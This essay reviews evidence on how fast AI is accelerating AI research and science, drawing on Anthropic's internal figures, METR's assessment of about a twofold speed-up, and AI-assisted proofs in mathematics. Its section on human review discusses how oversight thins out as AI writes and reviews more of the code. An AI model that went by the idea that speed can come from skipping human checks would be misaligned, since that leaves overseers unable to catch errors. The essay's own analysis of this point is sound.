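If a company cuts its training runs from 90 days to 9 on the same chips, each run has a tenth of the compute, so algorithms must become ten times as efficient before the new models match the old ones. If efficiency triples every year, this would take about 2.1 years, or about 11 weeks if AI researchers made progress ten times faster. Shorter runs therefore become more practical as research speeds up, although the company gives up some capability in the meantime. If efficiency in the shorter runs grew only 1.5-fold a year, as it has for small models, catching up at today's pace would take 5.7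 years.

### Data and automatic checking

Models also need data to learn from, and developers have relied heavily on internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that already outperform them.

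Researchers disagree about how far better algorithms can make up for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really improvement in the data. If Millidge is right, some past gains will be hard to repeat. For example, filtering poor material out of internet text is probably a one-time improvement. Data for later stages of training may be easier to expand, especially if AI systems help produce it.

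In mathematics and programming, developers can already get new training data without new human examples. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If a check takes a minute, one computer can do 1,440 a day. A biologist who has to wait three months to see how a treatment affects an animal can make only four attempts a year if each one builds on the last. Biologists can run many such trials side by side, but the results are noisier and each one costs far more.

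Automatic checking reduces the need for data but increases the need for compute, because the model has to generate the attempts to be checked. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will devote 20 per cent of its compute to generating training data, which leaves less for experiments.

Some results in AI research take longer to check than others. An agent can test within minutes whether a rewritten program runs faster, but the benefit of a new model design may appear only in a large training run.

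## What AI companies show so far: code, judgement and review

Until AI systems can do the whole of AI research, its pace also depends on the parts that people still do. Much of the public evidence about those parts comes from Anthropic. The company has published internal figures on its use of Claude, its own AI model, and it let METR study data that it keeps private. By late 2026, people and Claude divided the main stages of the work roughly like this:

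| Stage | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Claude wrote more than nine-tenths, and engineers directed it |
| Reviewing code | An automated Claude reviewer and people |
| Running an experiment with a fixed goal | Claude, often better than a skilled person |
| Choosing the next step in an investigation | People, increasingly with good suggestions from Claude |
| Leading a piece of research | Mostly people, though Claude led about a quarter of the work |
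| Choosing problems and deciding which results to trust | People |

### Code

Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase before February 2025, when the company released a tool that lets Claude edit and run programs. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic put the share for September at more than 90 per cent.

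The amount of code grew faster than Claude's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, though this figure may include some code that the earlier one left out.

Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code overstate productivity. One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa cites an early 2025 METR experiment that randomized which tasks developers could do with AI. Ten of the developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on the tasks where they could use it. Another reason is that people ask AI for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking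 of a project's statistics for one quick check.

Some of the extra work is useful but hard to value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so it did not save those four years.

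The code seems to work. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decided which attempts counted as successes, and the mix of tasks changed over time. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was about as good by mid-2026.

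### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

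Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how much waste the original program contains, so nobody should expect similar gains in real training runs. Comparing models with each other and with people is more informative. It shows that Claude has become far better than a skilled person at this kind of search, in which a model can try a change, time it and try again within minutes.

A larger project tested whether Claude could also choose the experiments. Claude worked on the problem of how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured results on a scale from 0 per cent, the weak model's own performance, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 on a test and the strong model scored 80, a method that reached 70 would be at 50 per cent.

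Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97 per cent. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working a normal week would have put in about 80 hours, roughly a tenth of the agents' time. The agents' result is therefore less impressive per hour of work, but a company can run many agents at once and get the answer sooner.

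People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A good score on a small, well-defined version of a problem is useful only if someone has picked a version that resembles the real one, and here the resemblance was imperfect.

### Choosing the next step

To compare Claude's choices about what to try next with those of researchers, Anthropic identified 129 moments in real working sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposed step or the researcher's was better.

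The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance alone could move either figure by eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The researchers had chosen badly at all 129 moments, so the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the models made the better choice only about 20 per cent of the time. If these two rates held generally, Mythos Preview would make the better choice more than half of the time only if researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion, because researchers who have chosen badly seldom know it at the time.

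Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It argues that automating everything else could still achieve a lot, even if these decisions matter most, because AI seldom advances through sudden insights. New designs as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is good at.

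Progress could therefore speed up a good deal without better judgement, but the need for judgement would still limit it. If setting the direction took 5 per cent of the work and only people could do it, Amdahl's law would allow at most a twentyfold speed-up. A poor choice of direction could also waste all the work that followed from it, even if that work was done faster.

### Leading whole projects

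In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish three things: how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their compute. For the first, it gave the estimate cited earlier, that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research work in August with only high-level supervision. This figure, like the success rates and the comparisons of next steps, relies on Claude models to rate Claude's work.

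By Benjamin Jones's formula, if AI did 26 per cent of the tasks instantly and at no cost, and people did the rest exactly as before, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast with rigid bottlenecks and 1.83 times as fast with θ at −1. Any larger gain would require AI to help with the work that people still lead.

The share is rising quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic presumably handed over the easiest work first, so the last few per cent may take much longer than the trend suggests.

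### METR's assessment

These figures describe what people and AI do, but they don't measure how much faster the models improve as a result. METR tried to estimate that directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

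The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many tests. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not include uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Other methods gave acceleration factors between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

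Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies a rise of only about a fifth without AI. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

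The result surprised some people who had expected bottlenecks to slow progress. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Greenblatt had also argued that limited compute would greatly reduce the benefit of faster staff. A doubling would therefore suggest that this limit is weaker than he thought, or that AI has sped up the staff much more.

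### Evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any private information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion, which is one of METR's most important.

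Some details of the arrangement affect how much to trust the result. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to Claude for its analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

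A company's public and private statements can differ in small but important ways. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a value above two plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers.

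The exact number mattered because Anthropic had promised to treat a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. It found that a staff survey in the report was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

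### From 45 times the code to twice the progress

Even if all the extra code were useful, a 45-fold increase in code per engineer would raise progress by much less than 45-fold, because researchers also do other work and need compute for their experiments. So if progress only doubled, that wouldn't show that most of the extra code was wasted.

Kwa's model allows for both. It assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding and that the elasticity of substitution between coding and their other work is one. Their output then rises with the square root of the amount of code. To get from researchers' output to the pace of research, Kwa borrows a rule of Greenblatt's:

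pace of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, the model gives these results:

| Increase in code | Increase in researchers' output | Increase in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.8 times |

The figure for an eightfold increase is close to what Anthropic privately estimated in August. For the third quarter, however, the model predicts a larger speed-up than METR found. It would predict a doubling if useful code had grown only 12-fold, about a quarter of the reported increase. The rest of the code may be long-winded or of little value. Some of the benefits may also come later, since code written in September can hardly have improved an AI model that METR assessed in October.

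In the model, researchers' non-coding work reduces the gain more than limited compute does. With an eightfold increase in code, non-coding work reduces the gain from 8-fold to 2.8-fold, and limited compute then reduces it to 1.8-fold. This supports the view that people remain an important bottleneck, but the result depends on assuming that AI doesn't speed up their other work at all. Kwa points out that if AI made that work even 1.3 times as fast, researchers' output would rise 3.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

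Anthropic described a similar pattern in April 2026. Kwa quotes its statement that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and fell well short of doubling the overall pace. By October, METR thought the pace had probably doubled, so either AI had begun to help more with judgement or engineering mattered more than expected.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

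*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's result and works backwards to the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the private version.

AI models improve because of better algorithms and larger training runs. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, and only the algorithms began to improve faster. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. If researchers and compute for experiments are equally important to finding better algorithms, with an elasticity of substitution of one, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple that rate of improvement with the same compute.

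Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and estimates a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

A tenfold speed-up of this kind is like giving each researcher ten days to think, read, write and talk for every calendar day, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. On this reading, AI has already removed much of the human bottleneck, even though people still choose the problems.

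The estimate is very sensitive to METR's figure. The table applies the same reasoning to four of METR's results. It leaves out Cotra's allowance for harder problems and treats all of the acceleration as caused by AI.

| Overall pace | How much faster algorithms must improve | How much faster researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
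| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, researchers need to be only about three times as productive, which is close to Kwa's best guess of 2.5 for coding tools alone. The staff's figure of twelve is weak evidence for a higher number. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Developers now have more practice with AI and far better tools, but there is little reason to think they have become good at judging their own productivity.

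METR's result also bears on whether compute limits research. Suppose researchers and compute for experiments were complements, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. Even infinitely fast researchers could then only double the rate at which algorithms improve, which would raise the overall pace to at most 1.5 times the old one. Reaching METR's central figure of 1.9 times would also require more compute for experiments than before. So if that figure is right and AI is the main cause, compute probably limits research less than this example assumes. A pace of 1.4 times the old one would not settle the question.

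Cotra expects the speed-up to compound, since better models will speed up researchers further, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By the same arithmetic, for progress to reach four times the old pace, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast and researchers would have to work 49 times as fast, more than five times the speed needed for a doubling. Staff estimates of their own productivity tripled between March and the autumn of 2026, from about four times to about twelve. If that growth was real and continued, reaching 49 times would take most of another year, or longer if the problems got harder. That would still be a very large acceleration, but slower than the extrapolation suggests.

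### Human review

Anthropic predicts that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. If they cannot review it as fast as Claude produces it, human review will become the bottleneck. This has already begun at Anthropic, which says that review slowed work down as its staff produced more code.

Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code. Reviewing eight times as much code equally carefully would take the whole working day. With 45 times as much, reviewing one day's code would take more than a week. Engineers must therefore be checking each line less thoroughly, leaving more checking to AI, or both.

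Every proposed change at Anthropic now goes through an automated Claude reviewer. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on the company's public website. People had missed those bugs, so this is an improvement. But if the amount of code rises eightfold and bugs per line stay constant, catching a third of them still leaves more than five times as many as before. The reviewer would have to catch seven out of eight to keep the number from rising. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may also overlook a mistake for the same reason it made it.

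Checking is a limit outside the company too. In its first weeks in a security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software, and repairing them became the slow part of the work. Anthropic's employees likewise have many more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Weitzman's model predicted this sort of backlog.

Review differs from most other bottlenecks because a company can choose to do less of it. A company can't train a large model without chips, but it can merge code that no person has read. This would speed up its work for a while, at the risk of errors that nobody notices until much later. How much human review slows AI research therefore depends partly on how much risk a company will accept.

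Anthropic expects that if AI could build its own successors, compute would determine the pace of progress and people would mostly oversee and verify the work of a "virtual lab". People could do this without limiting the pace themselves only if they checked a small part of the work, or if other software did most of the checking and they had good reason to trust it. Publishing figures on oversight as well as automation, as the company proposes, would help outsiders see which is happening. If AI led more of the work each month while people inspected less of it, some of the extra speed would come from skipping checks.

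## Where the limit has moved in science and mathematics

A scientist who studies AI can often test an idea by running a program. Most other scientists have to grow cells, build apparatus or recruit patients, so AI may give them more ideas than they can test.

### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, physical experiments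 and checking become the limit.

Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that, of the scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it checking AI's output and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. A scientist who works 45 hours a week, saves seven and spends a quarter of those checking would have 5.25 hours left, enough to do about 13 per cent more work. That is far less than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report.

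A survey like this is better evidence of where work is held up than of how much time AI saves. Scientists know what they are waiting for, but they can only estimate the hours AI saves by guessing how long the work would have taken without it. The developers in METR's early-2025 experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Codreanu and colleagues also recruited through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users.

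The survey cannot show that AI caused the backlogs, because a laboratory that lost its funding would also have more untested hypotheses, and the United States was cutting federal support for science. Codreanu said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, but that many seemed worth considering.

Usage records show how scientists use AI without relying on what they remember. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the work needed greater expertise. These records show that people still supervise the work, but they do not measure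 whether discoveries come sooner.

A backlog can still be useful if scientists choose well from it. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and AI increases the number it thinks of from 12 to 40. It still tests ten, but the best ten of 40 should be better than the best ten of 12, provided someone can identify them. A commenter on Blekhman's essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggested checking whether the ranking works by testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones and comparing their success rates.

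### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and computers can check proofs written in a formal language. If testing were the only limit left, AI should speed up mathematics much more than biology.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It implies that a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a large number has errors about as small as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a four-page note with no accompanying paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

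The Lean community and the contributors to Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
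- Several proof checkers accepted the result, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Nobody had to understand the argument to do any of this. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a 76,000-line version followed on 25 November and also passed computer checks. At 50 lines a page, it would fill about 1,500 pages instead of 340,000.

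AI can also speed up the checking of ordinary written proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. A mathematician had been reading the draft for months before it went online on 20 November. Within about eight hours of its release, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

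Certification was quick partly because the statement was already in Mathlib. In a new theory, someone first has to make sure the formal definitions mean what mathematicians intend. A proof checker cannot do that or judge whether a theorem is worth proving.

### What remained for mathematicians

Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided the approach until, in a line Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Many other problems have needed less guidance. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most from a single prompt.

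Understanding the proof will take much longer than checking it did. Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. He noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

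De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that such a proof is an answer but not yet a solution. A logical proof establishes that a theorem is true, while an intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. In the past, the two usually came together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without grasping its main ideas. AI can produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede accept that an inspiring argument with gaps is at least as serious a problem, since it may not establish its result.

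An accompanying explanation does not always solve this. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so certifying the Lean proof does not show that the written argument is correct.

Producing a readable proof can take people weeks. In September, Tao (2026) reported that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had spent several weeks reworking AI-assisted arguments about fluid equations into an acceptable form.

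A few days earlier, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could hold back its field. Because engineers can already simulate fluids well, much of the problem's value lay in the new ideas mathematicians might find while solving it. OpenAI published its solution within a week. The field did not stall, at least at first. By 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had a human-readable proof of a related result about the Euler equations, again with heavy use of AI.

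Human understanding limits progress in mathematics if the goal is for people to understand the results. It limits the production of new theorems much less, because an AI system can use a certified theorem in its next proof even if nobody understands why the theorem is true. AI may also help people catch up. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposes an experiment in using AI to enhance people's understanding of mathematics rather than replace it.

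### Whether discoveries have sped up

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compares public records from before and after January 2026 in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for signs that discoveries were arriving faster. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in finding security weaknesses in software:

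| Software | Weaknesses reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Reports credited AI with most of the increase in reported weaknesses for cURL and OpenSSL, but with only 11 per cent of Firefox's 2026 weaknesses and about 1 per cent of Microsoft's. Serious weaknesses generally increased less than minor ones. One database recorded 45 per cent more weaknesses in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 per cent. The second figure may rise, because attacks can come months or years after a weakness becomes public.

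METR thought mathematics had probably accelerated too. Monthly postings of combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, although more papers need not mean more discoveries. AI also helped solve three problems from five well-known lists, which METR considered weak evidence. The evidence is now stronger. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems between 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them, and August 2026. AI then helped solve two more, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, within about three months.

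METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven public measures of progress in algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. AI contributed five improvements to the NanoGPT contest, but they made up a fairly small share of its total progress. In image recognition, an AI system cut the record training time on a standard test by about 23 per cent, which was not unusually large compared with earlier improvements.

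Computers can measure many of these improvements automatically, so easy checking is not enough to make a field speed up. METR suggests that people may have spent more on AI for finding weaknesses, that AI may be better at some kinds of problem, or that the data may be poor. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast fits that explanation.

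In some cases, the remaining improvements may be hard to find. An exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered it from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only another 0.0024.

METR also points out that many discoveries came from simple prompts by people without specialist knowledge. That can hide the expertise that went into training the model, choosing the problem and verifying the answer.

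### Human judgement at each stage

In their earlier model, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl treated AI as a guide to which combinations of ideas to test. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, now divide research into four stages:

scientific productivity = question generation × idea generation × design × testing

In a drug search, the question might come from noticing that no known molecule binds to a faulty protein. The idea is a type of molecule that might work, the design is a specific candidate, and the test shows whether it binds.

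Because the formula multiplies the stages' chances of success, a weak stage lowers the value of all the others. Suppose a project has a 50 per cent chance of success at each of the question and design stages and a 20 per cent chance at each of the idea and testing stages. Its overall chance of success is 1 per cent. If AI made every stage except testing certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise to 20 per cent, and only better testing could raise it further.

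Agrawal and colleagues expect people to remain necessary because some stages of research need judgement, including weighing conflicting aims, noticing context and guessing at causes. A team with 20 existing ideas could combine them in over a million ways, but in the model it can effectively search only about 14 of those combinations, so it needs judgement to choose them well.

One example comes from research on judges' decisions about whether to hold defendants before trial. An algorithm altered photographs of defendants to make release look more likely, and people who described the changes identified two features: how well-groomed and how full-faced the defendants looked. People thus turned the pattern the algorithm had found into a hypothesis that researchers could test.

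Agrawal and colleagues assume the need for human judgement in their model rather than deriving it. They allow that AI could eventually acquire such judgement but expect this to remain hard for about ten years. AI may acquire parts of it sooner. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new research directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, though they usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question.

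The formula also leaves out the limit on testing capacity that the scientists in Codreanu's survey reported. It implies that doubling the productivity of question generation doubles the number of discoveries. If laboratories are already testing as much as they can, many of the extra questions will have to wait to be tested.

### Grants, approvals and hiring

Blekhman argues that AI does not shorten most of the delays in biomedical research. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from application. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and recruiting patients can take years. Scientists also wait for ethics and safety approvals, data agreements, new staff, visas and peer review. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project's time, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by just under 5 per cent.

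This calculation applies to a single project, but a laboratory can wait for one grant while it works on another project. Suppose each project needs an 18-month wait for a grant and then three years of research. A laboratory that applies for its next grant during the current project can finish a project every three years. If AI halved the research time, the laboratory could finish a project every 18 months, even though each grant would still take 18 months to arrive. Overlapping does not help when the next application depends on the current project's result, or when the laboratory runs out of money or space for animals.

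Many of these delays also depend on how institutions organise their work. Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company built its own animal facility, obtained approvals in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman credits these changes, rather than the AI, for the speed.

Few laboratories could quickly copy this. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate. Blekhman expects AI to transform science eventually, just as computers raised productivity once organisations had changed how they worked, which took more than a decade.

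### Whether AI could slow science down

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could make individual scientists more productive while slowing science as a whole. They call this the production-progress paradox. A scientist who publishes more papers may benefit, but other scientists have to find, read and check the additional work. In large fields, it is already hard for new ideas to get attention.

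Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), the study of 41 million papers mentioned earlier, gives this argument some support. Scientists who used AI published more papers and received nearly five times as many citations, according to Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026). But the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 per cent, and researchers engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less.

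In Codreanu's survey, about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas.

Scientists may be concentrating on areas where AI has made discoveries easier, so a narrower range of topics does not by itself mean slower progress. If AI tripled the number of papers, progress would slow only if the average paper contributed less than a third as much as before. Neither the narrower range nor the lower engagement measures that contribution. Mathematicians can at least judge progress against lists of famous unsolved problems, but most sciences have no comparable measure.
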